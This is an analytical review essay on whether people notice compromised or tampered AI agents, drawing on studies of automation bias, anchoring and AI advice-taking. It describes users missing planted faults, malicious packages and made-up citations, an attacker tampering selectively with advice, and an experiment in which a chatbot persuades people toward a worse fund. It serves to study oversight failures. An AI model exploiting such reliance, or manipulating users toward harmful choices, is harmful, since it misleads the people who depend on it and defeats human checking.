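In the last mode, vigilance degradation, users become less careful after good experiences. A teacher wrote that AI had once seemed to need double or triple checking, "but this was just fine". The researchers couldn't measure a decline over time in a single 40-minute session, and they acknowledge that they would need to follow people for weeks or months. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of how fast it might happen. Their participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That result is only suggestive, because just six people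 were in the second situation.

The HAT-Lab researchers think that some of these modes lead to others in a fixed order, which they call cognitive escalation. It starts with utility override, when people discover how much the agent can do for them. They begin to check only part of its work, and because nothing seems to go wrong, their trust grows. It ends in algorithmic adherence, when they stop exercising judgement altogether.

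This sequence is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They illustrate the stages with separate comments and don't trace any individual through them, or examine whether people who found the agent more useful went on to check less. The order could also be different, since someone who already likes to hand over decisions may check very little from the start and find the agent useful for that reason. The six modes also overlap. Vigilance degradation looks much like the middle of the sequence, so the modes are probably better treated as descriptions of related behaviour than as separate causes. Researchers could test the sequence by varying how useful the agent is and recording what people check from one task to the next.

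### Specialists, confidence and doubt

Technical specialists noticed something wrong slightly less often than everyone else, whether they saw the disclaimer (6.8% of tasks versus 9.6%), the reminder (18.4% versus 21.5%) or the alert (22.2% versus 26.5%). In the task with the malicious software package, where their knowledge should have helped most, none of the specialists with the disclaimer noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and assume that the agent is working properly.

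The gap is too small to support that conclusion. The percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for specialists and 33 of 342 for the others. If the two groups were equally good at noticing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Combining all three warning groups lowers that only to about 17%. Both calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat three tasks by the same person as if three different people had done them. For the malicious package, the figures are probably none of 22 specialists and three of 37 others.

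"Specialist" is also a loose term here. The researchers define specialists as people with advanced IT or coding expertise, but the group has 119 people, the same number who gave IT or technical work as their occupation. People in such jobs may have no security training. In a survey of developers, *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) found that 81% had seen insecure suggestions from coding tools, but only those with both a security background and long programming experience could reliably recognise them.

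Specialists do better, or at least no worse, when the measure of skill is closer to the task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Among the 21 people in *Beware EviLLM*, programming expertise had almost no relationship with the number of planted vulnerabilities they missed (a correlation of −0.14, well within what chance could produce). These results don't show that expertise protects people from an attack, but they give little reason to think it makes them more vulnerable.

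HAT-Lab's result on education is harder to dismiss. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of cases, against 10.7% for people with less education. By the researchers' test, such a gap would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. However, better-educated people may be less inclined to answer "unsure". A control group would have shown whether they also raised fewer false alarms.

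Before the tasks, participants rated their trust in AI, how often they checked its output and how confident they were of spotting problems. Confidence made little difference, as people who rated theirs lower noticed something 8.9% of the time, and the rest 8.0%. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern in confidence ratings given afterwards. People who had missed a fault rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. An organisation will therefore learn very little by asking its staff whether they would notice a compromised agent.

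The HAT-Lab paper reports conflicting results for trust and vigilance. One analysis divides participants into high and low scorers and finds no difference on either measure. Another compares average scores and finds that people who noticed an attack started with less trust (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96) and slightly more vigilance than those who did not. The text and the table for this second analysis also give different p-values. For vigilance, the text gives 0.045 and the table 0.054, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Any effect of vigilance is probably small.

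Doubt during the task was much more strongly related to noticing. Participants who felt that the output did not match their expectations noticed something 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. The split between participants with low and high trust in the output during the task was almost the same. The researchers see this as evidence for a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what an agent does. But participants rated consistency and trust after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked about noticing. Someone who has spotted a made-up citation will naturally report lower trust, so the doubt may be a result of noticing rather than its cause. The same problem affects the finding that people who reported relying on their own judgement noticed more, at 19.6% compared with about 11% for the rest.

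In *Beware EviLLM*, participants who had considered that the assistant might be malicious missed fewer of the planted vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.44). Having considered that it might make ordinary mistakes was barely related to how many they missed (−0.07). With only 21 participants, the first result is borderline significant, and the difference between the two could be chance. Still, a real difference is plausible, because someone who suspects an attacker would probably look for different signs than someone who expects honest mistakes.

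The HAT-Lab researchers also report that people recognise which tasks are risky but don't act on it. Participants gave the tampering in the medical task the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the sample questionnaire in the paper's appendix suggests that the ratings reflect hindsight, because participants are told about the manipulation before they rate how severe such a problem would be. The ratings therefore don't show that anyone felt at risk during the task.

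That order of questions also affects how to read the low rates of noticing. If participants filled in a questionnaire after each task, the first one alerted them to possible problems in the next two tasks, which makes it even more striking that so few noticed anything. If they filled them in at the end, as another part of the paper implies, they had to remember 20 to 25 minutes of work, and some may have forgotten an oddity they had seen at the time.

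## What is automation bias, and do experts escape it?

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. People make omission errors when they miss something the system did not flag, and commission errors when they act on its wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Psychologists began studying this behaviour in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and most of HAT-Lab's explanations for a missed attack describe it.

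Experts make both kinds of error. Experience reduces these errors in some experiments, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when software had suggested a wrong one. It is hard to tell how many of these errors show poor judgement, because a person who sensibly follows a good aid will be wrong whenever the aid is wrong.

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted faults to imitate ordinary malfunctions. To the person receiving the advice, a planted fault looks the same as tampering, so the results are relevant to tampering. But they don't show what happens when an attacker tampers only with the cases where bad advice would do the most harm.

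### Pilots and students in simulators

In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave airline crews a simulated emergency in which the automated monitoring pointed to one damaged engine and the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. About three-quarters of the crews whose electronic checklist read the aircraft's state automatically shut down the wrong engine, compared with about a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The study was small, but it suggested that automation could cause trained people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

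Mosier, Skitka and colleagues followed this up in 1998 with professional pilots used to "glass cockpits", where screens replace most of the dials. They regarded automation bias as a mental shortcut that people use instead of carefully searching for evidence. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed and other instruments showed the failure. They missed about 55% of the failures that came without an alert. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce the power to idle in response to such a message alone. Some also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

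No comparison group flew without automation, so these pilots may have missed some failures that anyone would have missed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students working with and without automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

The 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

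| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow, so they had little chance to make errors on those events.

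Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. They also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one person resisted all six, and 23% obeyed every one. (The report's discussion says that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events. Its own averages give 59%, and the 65% is probably the commission rate in the wrong place.)

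In the 1999 study, students with the aid scored five points higher across all 100 events than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on events where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. According to the paper's abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

Still, the students added very little beyond following the aid. Someone who followed its every instruction, and did nothing when it gave none, would have scored 88. If the students had kept their gains on the first 88 events and matched the unaided group on the other 12, they would have scored about 95.

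### Why people stop looking

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias. People may follow a machine to save effort, because they regard it as an authority, or because they feel it shares responsibility for the task. None of these clearly explains the students' results.

Students who used the aid tracked the target with the joystick about as well as the other students and gave similar ratings for difficulty and effort. If the aid had saved effort, we would expect them to have tracked better or found the session easier. They may still have saved a little effort without noticing.

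The authority explanation has a similar difficulty. On average, users thought that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Yet they followed it over gauges that they all remembered were always accurate. This is another case where people's reliance on a machine did not match their trust in it, in Lee and See's sense of those terms.

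Human advice can carry the same authority. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be the way people take advice when they are unsure.

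Some evidence supports shared responsibility as an explanation. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission and commission errors, and so did those who believed it made them more accurate. Both beliefs correlated with omission errors at 0.44. The correlations with commission errors were 0.59 for offloading responsibility and 0.66 for accuracy. However, students answered these questions at the end of the session, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

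The students also estimated how often the aid had been wrong. Those who gave higher estimates followed fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka reverses this result, writing that people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and then finds the overall results contradictory. The actual correlation is unsurprising, but it doesn't show that doubting the aid prevented errors, because students who checked the gauges more would also have seen more of the aid's mistakes.

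A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, as would be expected if each member relied on the other to keep watch. But the second member of each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and may have been too busy to watch.

These explanations don't settle whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or see it but give it too little weight. Skitka tested this with three imaginary emergencies in which students read what the computer and the gauges indicated and how reliable each was. In the first, 70 students chose which of two aircraft engines to shut down. The researchers scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and varied the stated reliabilities so that an unbiased group would average zero. The average was 0.01, and versions about a car and a nuclear power plant,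 with other students, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft version, people mostly chose whichever source was more reliable.

Skitka concluded that people weigh the evidence sensibly once they have it, but make commission errors because they don't check for it. This is good evidence that people don't simply prefer machines. However, a written scenario removes most of what makes checking hard, including having to notice a gauge while doing something else.

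Participants in the car and power-plant versions also preferred to act. At the power plant, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended an emergency shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated trouble (−0.38). The preference was stronger when a failure to act might release radioactivity. Aids usually recommend action, so some apparent automation bias may be a reluctance to do nothing when there could be danger. The pilots who shut down an engine after a fire warning may have felt the same reluctance.

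### Looking without taking it in

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that a person can check and still miss the evidence. They reviewed research on automation bias together with research on complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than its risk of failure warrants. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, studying complacency in people monitoring a machine and automation bias in people taking its recommendations. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that both depend on how people allocate attention.

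In their model, attention drifts away from the automated part of a job because of the system (such as its past reliability), the person's attitudes, and competing work. The person then looks at the raw evidence less often, or looks at it without thinking about it. This has no bad consequences while the system is right, which reinforces the habit. When the system fails, the person makes an omission error if it stayed silent and a commission error if it recommended the wrong thing.

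The model explains a result that Skitka's account does not. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, some operators who followed a wrong automated diagnosis had called up the readings that contradicted it but hadn't taken them in. The pilots' memories of nonexistent warning signs are also easier to understand if an automated message shapes what people think they have seen. The same may be true of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who exposed a fault without realising it. A record that someone opened a file is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

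Automated advice can also lead experts to spend less time looking at what it misses. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they had the prompts. The sample was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but the study compared each reader's performance with and without the prompts.

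The readers were experts, and so were the air traffic controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, published in 2005. The controllers had a device that identified potential conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. When it failed towards the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that both beginners and experts show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

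### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

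| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half the ratings wrong. Less experienced radiologists were also more swayed by suggestions that were too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests. Bias scores for these suggestions were 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the moderately experienced group and 1.2 in the very experienced group.

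Wrong advice may not account for all of these large falls in accuracy. The researchers did not test radiologists without the purported AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above its usual level, so part of the gap could reflect the loss of that help. A rating can also be wrong by a single step on the scale, which doesn't necessarily mean the radiologist missed a cancer.

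Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the result. It is unclear whether these differences made the bias stronger or weaker than it would be in practice. Radiologists might be more careful when a patient's care is at stake, but the frequent errors might have made them more suspicious than they would be of a good product.

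Other work supports the view that experience helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their seniors do. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level, a baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. According to the review, correct recommendations in the same study made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this figure must refer to odds unless the unaided professionals were right less than 10% of the time.

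*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either unaltered advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

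The physicians who received the altered advice reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore it. Among the experiments on medical experts, this comes closest to a test of tampering, since someone had rewritten a real model's output to mislead its readers. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so, as with the mammograms, some of the difference may come from losing useful help.

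Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a military context, with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. A short course could therefore move some people from too little reliance to too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it doesn't show what teaching them more would do.

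The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also says that automation bias varies between people and tasks. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

HAT-Lab's result on technical specialists is too weak to count against any of this. Overall, the evidence suggests that expertise helps most when it lets a person judge the particular answer in front of them. Very experienced radiologists can see that a rating doesn't fit an image, but knowing how language models work doesn't give a physician a comparable way to tell that a particular diagnosis is wrong.

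### When following the machine is reasonable

Many critics think "bias" is the wrong word for much of this behaviour. Alberdi et al. (2009) object even to "over-reliance", because they think it encourages people to misunderstand the causes. Organisations then respond with training or new procedures, which deal with only some of those causes.

Suppose that advice is wrong with probability *p*, that a check would reveal the mistake with probability *d*, and that an undetected mistake costs *L*. Checking is worth its cost, *c*, only if

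*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If advice is wrong once in a thousand times and a mistake would waste 100 hours, a check that catches every mistake is worth up to six minutes, and one that catches only half is worth up to three. Skipping a ten-minute check is therefore the right policy, even though it will occasionally lead to an embarrassing commission error.

Silence from a good alarm is evidence too. Imagine that a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a shadow is cancer. The software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows, and its errors are unrelated to hers. If it marks nothing, the chance of cancer falls to

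(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

She might reasonably order more tests at 30% but not at 4.5%. Whenever the software misses a cancer, she will be less likely to catch it than if she had worked alone, even though she has used the evidence perfectly. This could explain some of the fall from 71% to 39% among the breast-screening readers. Readers who looked less at unmarked areas might also have been using their time well if the software had missed few cancers in ordinary use.

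Moray and Inagaki similarly argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't show complacency. Someone watching several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails, even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would check each instrument and then find that people check less often.

Few experiments meet this standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came close in 2008, using the spacecraft life-support simulation. They worked out which readings an operator would need to verify each automated diagnosis, and found that people checked fewer. This is much better evidence than a count of missed faults. But full verification may involve more checking than is worthwhile when the aid is usually right, so Moray and Inagaki's objection still partly applies.

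Skitka's first experiment provides evidence against much of the objection, although it did not measure where people looked. Students without the aid caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other group, and they did no worse at the joystick task. The aid's users could presumably have caught most of these events too, without measurably harming their other work. When the aid contradicted a gauge they knew to be perfect, following the aid was never the better choice. The remaining defence is that the students had little at stake and may have preferred to relax.

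The 1998 pilots fell short of their own standard, since they said a fire message did not justify shutting down an engine. They also named a less drastic response that would have given them time to check, which weakens the argument that an engine fire is so dangerous that an unnecessary shutdown is the safer mistake.

The mammography experiment is the hardest to classify. Copying every suggestion in the 40 test cases would have given 70% correct ratings. If the accuracy figures in the table above apply to those cases, inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%. The first two groups would have done better by following the supposed AI every time. They accepted too many wrong suggestions, but they also departed from about a fifth of the right ones. We can't tell whether they relied on the advice too much overall or were bad at judging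 when to rely on it without knowing how well they would have done alone.

Experts can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with ordinary reference material, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model, but excessive deference is an unlikely explanation. Making them more sceptical of it could have made their diagnoses worse.

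Some of the evidence that AI advice helps experts comes from ordinary medical care, which makes it stronger in that respect than the evidence of harm. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. If readers had missed many cancers because the software hadn't flagged them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign of such harm.

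The trial supports relying on a well-tested system that makes ordinary errors, but tampering with a handful of examinations would hardly change either rate.

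## How does a machine's suggestion anchor a person's judgement?

A person can reject a machine's answer and still move towards it. Suppose a manager expects a repair to cost £40,000, but her purchasing software suggests £80,000. She thinks that is far too much and approves £55,000. Her company would record that she overruled the software, even though she agreed to pay £15,000 more than she first expected.

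Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number or answer seen first. In experiments, people typically move between 30% and 55% of the way from their own estimate to the advice. Moving that far is often sensible, so influence alone doesn't prove bias. But this influence gives an attacker who compromises the advice some control over decisions that people regard as their own.

### A number from a wheel

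In an experiment described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched it spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number shown, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. That 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point gap between the wheel's numbers, even though the numbers plainly had nothing to do with the question.

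Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. If anything from 25 to 45 seems plausible, someone adjusting down from an anchor of 65 stops at 45, and someone adjusting up from an anchor of 10 stops at 25. Later researchers argued that it can be reasonable to stop early, giving up some accuracy to save time.

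Other psychologists, notably Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, think the anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. To decide whether the answer could be 65%, people look for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still fresh when they make their own estimate. If so, more time may not help, because people would spend it considering lopsided evidence. The two processes could work together, and adjustment may matter more when people come up with the starting number themselves than when someone else supplies it.

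A machine's suggestion usually contains information about the right answer, unlike the random number from the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment. Someone who moves towards the suggestion may therefore be anchored by it or may be learning from it.

### How far people move, and how far they should

Researchers measure the influence of a suggestion by asking for an estimate before and after people see it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person then moves:

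weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the manager, this is (55 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.375. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and that it goes below zero or above one when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. Researchers often trim such values, which can hide strong reactions. An average can also mislead, since a group of eight would average 0.375 if three people adopted the advice completely and five ignored it.

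If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to meet halfway. Some of the errors then cancel, and the typical error falls by about 29%. More generally, the ideal weight on the advice is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of one's own error and *a* is that of the advice. If the advice is twice as accurate, the ideal weight is 0.8, and the manager's 0.375 would be too low. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. For algorithms, they cite an average of about 0.45, and for family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk, 0.54. None of these figures is evidence of excessive influence unless one also knows how good the advice was.

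A small risk of tampering hardly changes the ideal weight to give the software's figure. Suppose that the manager and the software are each typically wrong by £10,000, and that there is a 1% chance that an attacker has added £40,000 to the software's figure. If she has to use the same weight every time, the best weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. At that weight, an attack would raise her estimate by about £18,500, which is more than the £15,000 she actually moved.

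She could do better by taking the size of the gap into account. Without tampering, the two estimates would rarely be £40,000 apart, so if the errors follow a bell curve, a gap that large should raise the probability she assigns to tampering from 1% to about 36%. But if an attacker added only £15,000, the resulting gap could leave that probability below 2%, and the advice would still shift her judgement by about £7,000. Small manipulations are therefore hard to resist even for someone who weighs advice perfectly.

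Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The AI's errors were genuine, so the study did not test tampering. In the researchers' statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

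The predictions were less helpful around the 25% mark, the minimum share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test needs. In 38 of 560 estimates, experts followed the AI from the correct side of that mark to the wrong side, and in 29 they followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. So advice can make estimates more accurate on average but slightly worsen the decisions that depend on them.

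The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. An expert's second estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on what is in the image, so they would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI. The weight would include some of that agreement. The fall in error is better evidence that the experts used the predictions, though practice may explain part of it.

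### Time to think

If people adjust too little because they stop early, more time should help. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers first practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more with an AI model's prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, so the experiment is also a small test of tampered advice. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

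The researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring, but no group in this experiment judged the same students without the AI. People with 25 seconds may have read the students' details more thoroughly, and might have improved just as much without the AI's prediction.

A second experiment, with 479 people, included such a group. The researchers also gave participants three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a good chance of correcting its mistakes. The middle column of results covers cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

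| Group | Time on those cases | Correct on those cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, equal time for every case | about 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

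People who saw a wrong prediction were about 24 percentage points less accurate than people who worked alone for the same amount of time. Giving them 25 seconds instead of 18 made almost no difference. Accuracy rose somewhat when people had the extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low, but no group saw the confidence without the extra time, so it is unclear whether the time contributed. These results count against the idea that people would correct the advice if they had a few more seconds, and fit better with the idea that a suggestion changes how people read the evidence, though the experiment did not test this directly.

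Overall accuracy was about 61% or 62% in every group. The AI's right answers helped about as much as its wrong ones hurt, which is tolerable when errors are accidental. An attacker who chose the cases could cause the harm without the offsetting benefit.

Whether these participants were biased depends on what they had reason to believe. Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

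odds of passing = (odds from the student's details)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

All three exponents are 1 for an ideal reasoner, and anchoring means β is greater than 1. Suppose a student's details point three to one towards failing, the AI's prediction points two to one towards passing, and the prior odds are even. An ideal reasoner calculates the odds of passing as 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and predicts a fail. Someone with β = 2 squares the AI's 2, gets 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and predicts a pass.

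In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. It was in the practice cases, but only 58.3% of the predictions shown in the test were right. If the AI errs equally often on passes and fails, 85% accuracy justifies odds of 5.7 to 1 that a prediction is right, compared with 1.4 to 1 for 58.3% accuracy. A participant who reasoned perfectly from the stated accuracy would therefore appear to have a β of about 5. Much of what looks like anchoring here could be a reasonable response to a false reputation for accuracy, which an attacker can also exploit.

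### Whether the suggestion comes first

AI-generated summaries usually sit at the top of a search page, as *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) notes, so many people read them first. *First Impressions* (2026) showed people an AI summary either before or after users' reviews of a product. Their ratings agreed more with the summary's direction when it came first. The effect was 0.250 for attitudes to the product and 0.221 for intention to buy, each more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

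The order made little difference to how much the users' reviews influenced people. If people were always anchored by what they read first, the reviews should also have had more influence when they came first. Perhaps people who read the summary first use it to decide what to look for in the reviews, whereas people who have already read the reviews find little new in it. That would fit the evidence-based explanation of anchoring better than the adjustment explanation.

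*Thinking Twice* (2026) compared people who attempted brain teasers before getting help from ChatGPT with people who had it from the start. Those who tried first did better. But the AI's answers were helpful, so the experiment doesn't show that a first attempt protects people against bad advice.

Other changes to the presentation have had no clear effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with an AI model's recommendation. The study compared three ways of using a language model's analysis of the case and found no significant differences in accuracy or in how often people followed wrong recommendations or rejected right ones. Breaking an AI's reasoning into steps may therefore do little if people can still see the recommendation.

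### Influence without trust

Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance also applies to anchoring, since a source can influence people who would not have chosen it. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), a research poster, reports two experiments with 138 and 578 people. In each round of an investment game, participants chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI system or a human, and chose again. They earned more money for better decisions.

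In the first experiment, participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for AI) to 100 (a strong preference for humans). Yet the weight of advice averaged 0.43 and did not differ detectably between the two sources. The second experiment gave the same results. People with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they favoured, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, reported the same pattern in 2026 from more than 1,250 people, who may include some of these participants.

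*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour in three experiments with 1,176 people, who also had money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. Experts can show a similar split. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

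Some research finds that people resist AI advice. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found a strong "human superiority effect". RNZ's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* reports that 3,600 Americans were generally less likely to follow stock-market advice if they knew that AI was involved, but they were only imagining that they had received advice. People's expectations of what they would do may be closer to their stated preferences than to how they respond to an actual recommendation. The participants who followed ChatGPT but chose the professional suggest that preferences and behaviour can differ.

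People's attitudes to AI can still affect how well they use its advice. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people with a more positive view of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only when an AI system guided them. A low opinion of AI may partly protect people from its influence.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the closest test of deliberate manipulation. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Participants earned more if they invested well, so following advice to choose the worse fund cost them money (University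 of Bayreuth, 2026).

In one version, the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the sale, and its influence was just as strong, even though the disclosure gave people good reason to discount its advice. A human adviser with an incentive to promote one fund also swayed people, but significantly less. The chatbot could argue for its recommendation, so these effects include persuasion as well as anchoring.

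### When people reject the advice

Advice can also affect people who keep their original answer. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI system, that the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction, and made a final prediction.

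Participants were less confident after seeing the made-up estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. Some therefore kept their answer but were less sure of it.

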